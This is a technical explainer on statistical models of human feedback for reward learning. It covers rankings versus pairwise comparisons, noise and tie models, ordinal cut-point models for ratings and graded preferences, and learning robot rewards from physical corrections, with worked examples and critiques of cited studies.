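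When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each answer appeared in several pairs and so affected several separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The model then had to process each answer only once, and it predicted held-out comparisons much better.

This solved the overfitting, but the training objective still treated the pairs as separate comparisons, which matters most for systems that track their uncertainty. Suppose the rewards for A, B and C must be either 2, 1 and 0 or 0, 1 and 2. If a person ranks A first, B second and C third, the odds in favour of the first set are 20 to 1 under Plackett–Luce, but 55 to 1 if we multiply the probabilities of the three pairs. Multiplying the pairs therefore overstates the evidence, and the error can become much worse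 with longer rankings. InstructGPT's training loss is averaged over the pairs in each ranking, which prevents long rankings from dominating. But it also gives a ranking of nine answers no more weight than a ranking of four, although the person made eight choices instead of three.

Splitting rankings into pairs can still recover the right reward. In Plackett–Luce, the probability that A ranks above B is the Bradley–Terry probability, whatever else is in the ranking, so the only error is treating the pairs as independent. Zhu and colleagues proved that fitting pairs and fitting whole rankings both converge to the true reward as the number of rankings grows, if the reward is a linear function of known features and people really follow Plackett–Luce. Fitting whole rankings gives a smaller error in the limit of many rankings. In simulations with up to 500 rankings of four or nine items, whole-ranking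 fits had the lower error as the data grew, and the advantage was larger with nine items.

The simulated people in that study followed Plackett–Luce, so the result does not show that whole rankings are better with real people. Someone who chooses carefully at the top and carelessly at the bottom violates Plackett–Luce, and fitting the whole ranking can then lose its advantage. Long rankings are also hard to produce. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options, and InstructGPT's labellers were sometimes given more.

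Under Plackett–Luce, one ranking of several copies of A and several copies of B would provide several independent comparisons. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that such rankings can reduce the number of questions a learner needs, but notes that this reduction may be an artefact of the model, since a person is unlikely to judge identical copies independently.

Developers have sometimes fit reward models to whole rankings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the developers of the early Starling models used a Plackett–Luce loss to train reward models with 7 and 34 billion parameters. Pairwise models remain more common. Of the seven training methods that Raheja and Pochhi compare in their 2026 survey, four use Bradley–Terry and none uses Plackett–Luce.

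Rankings contain some information that separate pairwise comparisons lack. Suppose half of all people rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. If each person answers only one comparison, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone answered at random. Asking each person to rank all three reveals the two groups. Raheja and Pochhi report a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

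### Errors that do not depend on the reward gap

Under Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's model, people make most of their mistakes on close calls. But a labeller who clicks the wrong button or stops paying attention can also reject an option that is far better. The 10 percent chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed allows for this:

P(person picks A) = 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

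The random-answer term gives a wrong pick a probability of at least 5 percent, which limits the effect of any one wrong label. Suppose A is better than B by 8 under reward 1, and the two are equally good under reward 2. If the person picks B by mistake, the plain logistic rule favours reward 2 by about 1,500 to 1, and it takes eleven correct picks of A to reverse this. With the random-answer term, the mistake favours reward 2 by only 10 to 1, and four correct picks are enough.

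The same thing happens when a system searches for a single best-fitting reward. One can measure a wrong label's influence on the fit by how quickly the label's log-probability rises as the fitted reward gap shrinks.

| Fitted gap | Normal | Logistic | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Under the normal curve, the pull of a contradicting label on the reward estimate grows with the estimated gap, so the tails affect learning even though they hardly affect predictions. Under the logistic curve, the pull levels off at 1. With the random-answer term, it falls towards zero, and the system in effect treats a label that contradicts a very large gap as a mistake.

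The random-answer term overestimates the reward gap if people are more careful than it assumes. Suppose a person picks A 90 times out of 100. The plain logistic rule gives a gap of 2.2, while the rule with random answers gives 2.8 because it treats some of the ten picks of B as random. If the person picks A 95 times or more, the second rule has no finite best-fitting gap. Christiano and colleagues list the term among the changes that helped in their early experiments, but their published ablations, which removed components one at a time, don't isolate its effect.

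*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives its simulated teachers both kinds of error. Their answers depend on β, and each answer also flips with a fixed probability ε. A 5 percent flip probability is equivalent to a 10 percent chance of answering at random. Telling the two kinds of error apart in real data requires pairs with an obvious winner, because a low β and a high ε have similar effects on close calls.

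People can also err by favouring whichever option appears first (or second), regardless of quality. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1977 to include such order effects. In the logistic formula, this amounts to adding a constant to the reward gap in favour of one position.

### Ties and "about equal" buttons

Sometimes people cannot say which option is better. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from a dialogue dataset released by Anthropic. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of programme the user wants. The labeller had to pick one. Across ten reward models trained on the dataset, the average difference in reward between the two answers was 0.003.

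Many interfaces therefore include a button for ties, and there are two standard ways to model it. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed in 1967 that people cannot perceive differences below a threshold α, and declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than that:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(α − gap))

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(α + gap))

where the gap is β × (r(A) − r(B)), and a tie has the remaining probability. Davidson's model, from 1970, starts instead from Luce's axiom, which requires the odds of A against B to stay the same when a tie is possible. It gives the three answers these weights, and divides each by their sum:

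A preferred: exp(β × r(A))

B preferred: exp(β × r(B))

Tie: 2ν × √(exp(β × r(A)) × exp(β × r(B)))

In Davidson's model, the parameter ν controls how common ties are. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes the model as a two-step process in which the person first either declares a tie or decides to choose, and any choice then follows the Bradley–Terry rule. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends the model to ties among more than two items.

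The difference between the models matters even to developers who use neither, because it determines the effect of simpler ways of handling ties. Some developers drop ties, while others count each one as half a win for both sides. Christiano and colleagues counted half-wins when a person marked two clips as equally good, and dropped the pair only if the person could not compare them. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), an earlier chatbot ranking by Chiang and colleagues also counted ties as half a win. Forcing people to choose has the same effect on average as counting half-wins, if they pick at random when they see no difference.

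In the next table, the true gap is 2, and both models use parameters that make equally good options tie half the time.

| | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that A is preferred | 0.711 | 0.534 |
| Probability of a tie | 0.246 | 0.393 |
| Probability that B is preferred | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| Bradley–Terry gap after dropping ties | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| Bradley–Terry gap after counting ties as half | 1.61 | 1.00 |

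If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties loses data but doesn't distort the reward. Counting each tie as half a win for each option halves every reward gap at this setting of ν, which changes only the scale. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, both shortcuts distort the reward. Dropping ties exaggerates the gaps, and counting them as half wins shrinks them.

Liu, Ge and Zhu proved the result about shrinkage for the Rao–Kupper model. The amount by which a gap shrinks has an upper limit, which is 0.51 at the setting in the table, so small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones. A gap close to zero shrinks by a quarter, and a gap of 4 by 12 percent. The order of the options never changes, so the distortion matters mainly when training weighs the size of a reward gap against something else, such as the drift penalty. Liu, Ge and Zhu also propose a correction for datasets without ties.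 In their experiments on data with ties, the tie-aware model produced better language models than Bradley–Terry did. However, other language models had supplied the tie labels, because datasets with human ties were scarce.

Developers often avoid the problem by discarding close pairs. Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, using only pairs in which the labeller had marked one answer as better or significantly better. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested whether such pairs could be useful. For a translation task, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the two with the closest scores as a tie and the two with the most different scores as a clear pair.

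Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made the translations worse. Versions of DPO based on Rao–Kupper and Davidson avoided this decline, and matched ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone while drifting less from the starting model. They also learned to recognise ties. When Rao and Kupper's rule was used to classify new pairs, a model trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 87 percent of the clear pairs but only 33 percent of the ties. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both, identified 75 percent of the clear pairs and 72 percent of the ties.

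The comparison was somewhat unfair to ordinary DPO because it counted each tie as a win for the translation with the slightly higher score, when it could have counted the tie as half a win for each. The ties also came from automatic scores, so the experiment cannot show which model describes people who press an "about equal" button.

Evidence from outside preference training is less favourable to special models for ties. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) ranked machine-learning algorithms by their results on many datasets. Davidson's model for ties fitted them clearly worse than simple rules such as ignoring ties or splitting them. The data were not human judgments, but the result is a reason to check the fit before adopting a more complicated model.

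Rao and Kupper's model is also easier to extend to other answer options. Its threshold divides the perceived difference into three intervals, one for each answer, and a developer can add more cut-points for answers such as "slightly better".

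## Ratings and graded preferences as rewards cut by thresholds

Developers can use a rating, such as six out of seven for a summary, even though the person has not chosen that summary over another. They do this by extending Rao and Kupper's idea of a threshold to several thresholds. The same model covers comparisons in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one option, with answers such as "slightly better".

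### Why a score does not fit the choice formula

In the choice formula, every possible answer must stand for some behaviour. When Metz and colleagues write ratings in this form, their grounding function maps every score for a trajectory to that same trajectory. Suppose the trajectory has a return of 4 and the person can give any score from 1 to 10. Each score has the weight exp(4β), so each has a probability of 1/10. A return of −4 gives the same probabilities, so the score provides no evidence about the reward.

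The formula fails here because it assumes that people pick answers that lead to good behaviour. A rater who gives a trajectory a ten is only reporting how good it was, and the rating does not make it any better.

Jeon and colleagues avoid this difficulty with praise (+1) and punishment (−1), because they let praise stand for what the robot did and punishment for what the person expected. The formula then becomes

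P(praise) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(what it did) − r(what the person expected))))

They cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. With β = 1, a return of 4 earns praise with probability 0.73 from someone who expected 3, but only 0.12 from someone who expected 6. If expectations rise as the robot improves, the same behaviour earns less praise, and a system that counts each +1 as a fixed amount of reward will wrongly infer that the behaviour has become worse. A drawback of this model is that the designer has to guess the expected trajectory, because nobody observes it.

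In this formula, the expected return is the threshold. The person praises what seems better than that and punishes what seems worse. A five-point scale needs four thresholds.

### Cut-points for a single score

The usual reference for the ordinal threshold model is a 1980 paper by the statistician Peter McCullagh. The rater forms a noisy inner value, equal to the reward plus random noise. Ordered cut-points c₁, c₂ and so on divide the possible values into intervals, and the rating reports which interval the inner value falls in. If the noise follows a logistic distribution and β = 1, then

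P(rating is k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(r − cₖ))

and the probability of exactly k is this value minus the corresponding value for k − 1. Normal noise gives a similar model, the ordered probit, just as it gives Thurstone's model for comparisons.

The intervals can vary in width, and the cut-points can vary between raters. In the next table, three people rate the same summary, which has a reward of 1 for all of them.

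| Rater | Cut-points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| Strict | −1, 1, 3, 5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2.5 |
| Avoids extremes | −5, −1, 1, 5 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 3.4 |

A system that ignored these differences would estimate that summaries sent to the strict rater were a full point worse. It would also miscalculate how strongly a top score favours a high reward. A 5 favours a reward of 3 over a reward of 1 by 4.2 to 1 if it comes from the first rater, and by 6.6 to 1 if it comes from the rater who avoids extremes.

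Estimating each person's cut-points requires some items that several people have rated. Otherwise, the ratings cannot distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to receive bad summaries, because adding the same constant to a rater's cut-points and to the rewards of their summaries leaves the probability of every rating unchanged. Comparisons mostly avoid this problem, since a rater's strictness applies equally to both options and cancels.

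White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that ratings let a person report that two clips are both bad, which a comparison does not. For language models, ratings can also place answers to different prompts on one scale, which comparisons within a prompt cannot. But this works only if people apply the same standards to answers about cooking as to answers about tax.

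### An early system for learning from ratings

White and colleagues had people rate clips of simulated robots one to two seconds long. They set the boundaries between ratings to match how often the person used each one. If someone called 30 percent of the clips "bad", the first boundary went where 30 percent of the predicted returns lay below it. A rating between boundaries b and b′ then had a probability proportional to

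exp(−k × (R − b) × (R − b′))

where R is the clip's predicted return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a higher k means less noise.

This formula differs from McCullagh's. The product in the exponent equals the squared distance from R to the middle of the interval, minus a constant that depends on the interval's width. So the rater makes a noisy choice among the ratings, favouring those whose midpoint is close to the clip's return. Ratings can therefore fit the choice formula if we assume that raters aim to be accurate rather than to obtain reward.

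Two later papers criticise this method. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) objects that its loss ignores the order of the ratings, and so penalises mistaking a 3 for a 4 as much as mistaking it for a 1. This objection is at most partly right, because the boundaries between ratings are ordered. With five equal intervals and k = 30, the setting that White and colleagues plot, the rating "ok" has a probability of 0.19 for a clip in the middle of the "good" interval and 0.006 for one in the middle of "very good".

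*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) says that the loss pulls predicted returns towards the middle of each interval. This is roughly true of the intermediate ratings, where McCullagh's model has the same effect, but not of the top rating, whose probability rises from 0.76 in the middle of its interval to 0.92 at the end of the scale.

In the main experiment, 20 people each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes comparing pairs. They gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons, partly because a comparison requires watching two clips. On the two tasks with a known score, agents trained on ratings did about as well as agents trained on comparisons, or better. Participants had only two ratings available, so the experiment did not test the spacing of the boundaries between ratings. In a smaller test, one of the researchers rated clips on scales with two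 to eight levels. Scales with three to seven levels worked better than those with two or eight, though each was tested in only three runs.

### Saying how much better

For a graded preference, the cut-points apply to the difference between two rewards, as in Rao and Kupper's model of ties, which has fewer cut-points.

Suppose A is better than B by 1, β = 1, and the cut-points are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. The probability of "much better" is the chance that the noisy difference exceeds 3, which is 1 / (1 + exp(3 − 1)) = 0.12. The chance that it exceeds 1.5 is 0.38, so "better" has probability 0.38 − 0.12 = 0.26. The probabilities of the remaining answers are found the same way. The last column of the table shows how many times as likely each answer is when the true difference is 1 as when it is −1.

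| Answer | Noisy difference | Probability | Odds for 1 over −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 3 | 0.12 | 6.6 |
| A better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | 4.5 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.24 | 2.3 |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B slightly better | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| B better | −3 to −1.5 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| B much better | below −3 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

A plain choice of A would give odds of 2.7. A strong answer therefore gives more evidence than a plain choice about which option is better, and "slightly better" gives somewhat less.

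However, "slightly better" gives more information about the size of the difference than a plain choice of A does. It is 5.3 times as likely if the difference is 1 as if it is 4. A plain choice of A is always more likely under the larger difference, here by a factor of 1.3. If every answer for a pair is "slightly better", the best-fitting difference is therefore 1, the middle of the interval, whereas there is no finite best fit if A wins every plain comparison.

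*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and graded preferences for the same pairs of language-model responses. People scored each response on five-point scales, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, people still consistently preferred one 45.5 percent of the time. The threshold model predicts something like this, because two responses can differ in reward and still fall in the same interval.

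Each published label, however, is the rounded average of the three most similar answers for that pair. The form had no "about equal" option, so the 22 percent of pairs labelled zero are pairs on which people disagreed. Anyone who fits a threshold model to these labels treats disagreement between people as one person's judgement that the responses are equally good.

### Shortcuts and what they assume about raters

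Most developers who collect graded preferences have modified the logistic loss instead of using cut-points. Meta's Llama 2 used a margin. For a grade with margin m, training maximises

log( 1 / (1 + exp(m − gap)) )

where the gap is the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. One set of margins that Meta tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

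In the threshold model, this expression is the log-probability that the person gives this grade or a stronger one, with a cut-point at m. The margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as "at least slightly better", and it keeps pushing the gap upwards even when the answer suggests the gap is small. It also cannot describe a real rater, because the probabilities of the different answers do not sum to one. With margins of 1, 2 and 3 and a gap of 5, they add up to 2.8.

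Wang and colleagues introduced a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary logistic loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade. They note that this amounts to repeating the pair in the data. The loss therefore counts a single "much better" judgement as if three people had independently chosen A.

Soft labels, which Apple used for its language models in 2024, replace the grade with a probability. "Slightly better" might become a 75 percent chance that A is preferable, which training treats as if 75 out of 100 people had chosen A. This confuses how strongly people prefer A with how many people prefer it. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a summary without a typo to the same summary with one, but most would call the corrected version only slightly better.

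The typo is also a problem for the threshold model. In the example above, "slightly better" has a probability of at most 0.245, because its interval is narrow compared with the noise. Learning the cut-points from data can widen the interval, but the same cut-points and noise still apply to every pair, including pairs that people find hard to judge.

The next table compares the rules, using the cut-points above, margins and weights of 1, 2 and 3, and soft labels of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. The second and third columns show the best-fitting gap when every answer about a pair has the same grade.

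| Rule | Gap if always "slightly better" | Gap if always "much better" | Odds for 1 over −1 from "slightly better" | Odds from "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1.0 | no limit | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| Margin | no limit | no limit | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Scaled | no limit | no limit | 2.7 | 20 |
| Soft labels | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Another shortcut multiplies the gap by the strength of the answer. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a platform where people compare two videos by placing their answer anywhere between them. Under the platform's logistic loss, an answer exactly in the middle has the same effect as no answer, even though it should count as evidence that the videos are about equally good.

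For single scores, the simplest shortcut is regression, which minimises the squared error between reward and score. Metz and colleagues use this method. It gives the best fit if each score equals the reward plus normal noise of constant size. This implies that the steps on the scale are equal, that everyone uses the scale in the same way, and that scores could go beyond its ends. Metz and colleagues simulated their ratings by cutting the range of returns into ten equal intervals, so the first two of these assumptions held by design. Their results therefore cannot show how well regression works with uneven human scales.

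Wang and colleagues compared regression with the comparison losses on the same prompts and responses, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. Regression on helpfulness scores reached 93.0 percent and the scaled loss 92.7, while the plain logistic and margin losses both reached 91.5. Training first on the scores and then on the graded preferences with the scaled loss reached 93.7 percent, the best result for a combination without further adjustment.

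The researchers conclude that the data format matters little as long as the loss uses the strength of preference. The scaled loss results fit this conclusion, but the margin loss results do not, since that loss also used preference strength and gained nothing over plain comparisons. Regression has the practical advantage that a predicted score of 3 still means "mostly helpful", whereas the rewards from their best comparison model ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark.

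### Learning the cut-points from data

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested the threshold model directly on graded preferences, learning the cut-points together with the reward. They trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two datasets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, and compared six losses. Three were the margin, scaled and soft-label shortcuts. The other three used cut-points:

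- The symmetric model maximises the likelihood of the answers and makes the cut-points mirror each other around zero.
- The asymmetric model is the same but lets every cut-point vary freely.
- The all-threshold loss adds up a separate penalty for each cut-point that the reward difference is on the wrong side of.

The cut-points must be symmetric if swapping the two responses reverses people's answers. Calling A much better than B is the same as calling B much worse than A, so asymmetric cut-points can only represent a bias towards one position on the screen.

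The all-threshold loss has a weakness similar to that of splitting a ranking into pairs. Interpreted as a likelihood, it treats one answer as independent yes-or-no judgements, one for each cut-point. With the six cut-points from the earlier example, "much better" would favour a difference of 1 over −1 by about 400 to 1, compared with 6.6 to 1 under the threshold model.

#### Why the cut-points need a penalty

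When rewards and cut-points are learned together, there may be no finite best solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some reward function and set of cut-points put every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying the rewards and cut-points by any number above 1 improves the fit.

For example, a pair with a reward gap of 1 gets the label "slightly better" with probability 0.245 when that label covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Doubling the gap and both thresholds raises the probability to 0.46, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.99, because the noise stays the same size and so becomes smaller relative to them.

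The proof requires a perfect fit to the training data, which is impossible if the same pair appears with conflicting labels. Still, the cut-points kept growing throughout training in a run without any safeguard. The researchers prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cut-points. The penalty also limits the rewards, so the developer's choice of penalty partly determines the reward scale.

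#### How well the threshold model did

Afsharrad and colleagues report that their methods "consistently match or exceed the baselines", and that the symmetric model consistently outperforms the asymmetric one. They evaluated every trained model on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, which gives twelve settings. The table below summarises their results.

| Loss | Mean accuracy over twelve settings | Settings in which it was best |
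|---|---|---|
| Symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
| All-threshold | 68.0% | 1 |
| Asymmetric thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| Soft labels | 66.8% | 1 |

The symmetric model did best on average and came first in seven of the twelve settings, but at least one shortcut beat it in the other five. The other two threshold methods did worse on average than the scaled and margin losses. So the results support the symmetric version of the threshold model but not threshold methods in general.

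The symmetric model beat the asymmetric one in ten settings, which the researchers take as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But if people's answers were symmetric, the asymmetric model's freely varying cut-points should have ended up nearly symmetric, and it should have performed about as well. A 3.5-point difference from a few extra parameters may instead reflect unstable training. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

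The researchers also checked whether the symmetric model could predict the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label for 29.7 percent and came within one level for 72.5 percent. According to Wang and colleagues, 22 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs have a label of zero and another 33 percent are one level away, so if the held-out pairs are similar, always guessing zero would be exactly right for 22 percent and within one level for 55 percent. The model had learned something about strength, but its exact predictions were not much better than a constant guess. On HelpSteer3, it predicted the exact label for about 55 percent of pairs and came within one level for about 85 percent.

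For comparison, the researchers trained models with the three shortcuts and fitted cut-points to their rewards afterwards. These models predicted the exact label for 11 to 16 percent of the pairs and came within one level for 37 to 49 percent. The researchers conclude that cut-points must be learned together with the reward. But always guessing zero would have given better results, and cut-points could produce that guess with any reward function if the middle interval were wide enough. A likely reason for the poor results is that the researchers fitted the cut-points to pairs the models had trained on, where reward gaps tend to be larger than on new pairs. Fitting them to separate pairs would have been a fairer test.

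In another comparison, the symmetric model ranked 282 RewardBench pairs wrongly, against 433 for a plain logistic model that ignored the grades. This is a large improvement, though the comparison used one language model and one dataset. The average reward gap on the wrongly ranked pairs also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. But the penalty on the cut-points also shrinks the rewards, so the drop does not support the researchers' conclusion that the remaining errors were much less severe. To make the gaps comparable, they would have to be divided by the typical gap in each model.

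#### The noise tests

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted between 25 and 100 percent of the training labels for the symmetric model. In one test, they moved each affected label up or down one level at random. The model then scored between 80.8 and 84.6 percent on RewardBench, with the highest score when every label had been moved. With clean labels, it scored 84.3 percent.

The researchers call this systematic noise and suggest that the cut-points absorb the bias. But moves in random directions largely cancel, so there was little bias to absorb. A move of one level also cannot reverse a preference, since "slightly better" can become "equal" or "better" but not "slightly worse", and RewardBench tests only the direction of the preference. A test with raters who all exaggerate, or who each have their own cut-points, would be closer to the problem threshold models are meant to solve. The scores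 also varied by nearly four points with no clear trend, which is a reason for caution about the two-point lead in the main results.

The other test replaced original labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell to 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels replaced, 75.7 percent with half and 53.2 percent with all of them, so the model still learned a good deal when half the labels were random. The researchers did not repeat the test with the shortcuts, so it does not show that thresholds handle noise better.

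### Ordinal rewards without human grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to output a probability for each rating a response might receive on an ordered scale. The probability that one response beats another is the probability that a rating drawn at random from the first response's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. The model can learn these distributions from ordinary comparisons, and the distribution for a response that divides opinion can have two peaks, one low and one high.

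Comparisons alone do not determine what a high rating means, so the researchers add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some responses, which push the probability into the matching part of the scale. These labels changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by less than one point in either direction. This is unsurprising because most such tests require picking the best of several responses, and a shift that affects all of them equally does not change their order.

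Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, obtain ratings from ordinary chatbot conversations without asking users for any. A language model reads the user's next message and assigns the previous response to one of four levels: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement or explicit satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82 percent expressed no clear judgement, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. After discarding the neutral cases and recovering some implicit praise, the researchers had 186,000 labelled responses.

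Their reward model estimates the probability that a response lies above each of the three boundaries between levels. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected level. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. Training does not require the levels to be equally spaced, but the sum gives each step the same value. The reward also always lies between 1 and 4, so two excellent responses may get nearly the same reward even if one is much better.

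The version with 8 billion parameters scored 86.0 percent on RewardBench, below seven of the eight reward models in the comparison. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether length and style mislead a model, it scored 69.7 percent, and the best of the others scored 62.8. With the amount of data held constant, labels from ten times as many users produced better reward models, possibly because each user's standards then matter less.

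But user satisfaction is not always a good guide to quality. People often react angrily when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request. Cut-points can adjust for a user who is hard to please, but they can't correct for this kind of reaction. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such cases and corrected 572 labels. Without this step, the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter model fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent on pairs where refusing was right, and rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent on pairs where answering was right.

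## Corrections and interventions as choices among unseen alternatives

A push on a robot arm is a force at one moment, but a reward function scores whole trajectories. To learn from the push, the system has to guess which trajectory the person wanted and what else they could have done.

Most robot arms do not learn from being pushed. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the reward.

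### From a push to a likelihood

The reward in their model is a weighted sum of features, such as a mug's height above the table or its distance from a laptop. A trajectory ξ has reward θ · Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) is the trajectory's feature totals and θ is the weights that the robot has to learn.

The robot first spreads the push along its planned path:

ξ(corrected) = ξ(planned) + μ × A⁻¹ × U

U has one entry for each point on the path, all zero except the one for the moment of contact. μ sets how far the path moves, and the matrix A measures the size of a deformation. If A were the identity matrix, only the touched point would move, leaving a spike in the path. A matrix that penalises differences between neighbouring points makes the rest of the path move with the touched point.

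For example, if a path has a fixed start, a fixed end and five points in between, a push that lowers the middle point by 6 cm lowers the five points by 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 cm. This is the smallest deformation, as measured by A, that moves the middle point to its new position and keeps both ends in place (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021, *Physical Interaction as Communication*).

This step, the grounding function for corrections, is a guess about what the person has in mind. The 2017 study used a matrix based on acceleration and the 2021 paper used one based on velocity, so the same push produces a different corrected path in each. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that preferences about a motion's timing would need a different approach.

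The robot then scores the corrected path and subtracts a cost for effort:

P(ξ(corrected) | ξ(planned), θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ(corrected)) − λ × ‖ξ(corrected) − ξ(planned)‖²)

This is the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, applied to all the paths that a push could produce. The effort penalty, with strength λ, accounts for people who stop early. For example, someone may leave the mug a little higher than they would like because lowering it further is not worth the effort.

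### Updating the reward while the arm moves

The robot has to respond within a fraction of a second, so Bajcsy and colleagues make several approximations:

- The robot plans as if it will know the true weights one step later, so it never moves just to find out how the person will react.
- It scores the path that a push implies, instead of computing the long-run value of the push under every candidate reward.
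- It measures effort by how far the path moves, not by the force itself.
- It treats pushes as independent given the reward.
- It keeps one best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief. The prior is a normal distribution around the initial weights θ₀, with variance α.
- It approximates the denominator of the likelihood, which covers every possible corrected path, by looking only at paths close to the planned one.

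With the last approximation, the likelihood becomes

exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ × ‖ξ(corrected) − ξ(planned)‖²), where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ(corrected)) − Φ(ξ(planned))

The effort term does not contain θ, so it no longer affects the estimate. After adding the logarithm of the prior, the robot has to maximise

θ · (sum of ΔΦ over all pushes) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = θ₀ + α × (sum of ΔΦ), which the robot can compute one push at a time:

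new θ = old θ + α × ΔΦ

A feature gains weight if the corrected path has more of it than the planned path did.

Suppose a robot carrying a mug uses two features, how low the mug is and its sideways distance from a laptop, each measured in centimetres and summed over the five points of the path. Their initial weights are 0 and 1. The person pushes the mug down by 6 cm and accidentally moves it 2 cm towards the laptop. Summed over the five points, the path becomes 18 cm lower and 6 cm closer to the laptop. With α = 0.05, the weight on lowness rises to 0.05 × 18 = 0.9, and the weight on distance from the laptop falls to 1 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.7. The robot plans a new path with these weights and carries the mug lower for the rest of the task, but the accidental movement has also wrongly reduced the weight it gives to distance from the laptop.

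The approximate denominator has a less visible drawback, which is that it can favour too large a weight. Consider only the downward part of the push, and let θ be the weight on lowness. Lowering the middle of the path by d cm adds 3θd to the reward. Suppose the longer path reduces the reward by d²/8 and the person's effort reduces it by another d²/8. The best push is then 6θ cm deep. Under the full likelihood, a 6 cm push favours a weight of 1 over a weight of 2 by about 8,100 to 1, because a person with a weight of 2 would probably have pushed about 12 cm. The approximate likelihood favours 2 over 1 by about 66 million to 1, because it compares the push only with leaving the path alone.

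The estimate no longer depends on the alternatives that the person did not choose, and only the prior keeps it reasonable. With α = 0.05 the estimate is 0.9, but with α = 0.1 it would be 1.8. In practice, the person also limits the error by letting go once the path looks right.

Losey and colleagues compared the approximate method with one that keeps a full belief, in a simulation with a single unknown weight. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the approximation and 0.55 for the full belief. However, because the researchers had chosen α to make both methods' first updates the same, the test could hardly reveal an error of scale.

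Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The robot arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop, and people had to correct it. They used significantly less force and time with the learning robot than with one under impedance control. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the other, but they did not find its reactions easier to predict. The researchers had shown participants the path to aim for and given the robot the relevant feature for each task. In this setup, learning from pushes worked better than ignoring them, but the study did not test whether people push in the way the likelihood predicts.

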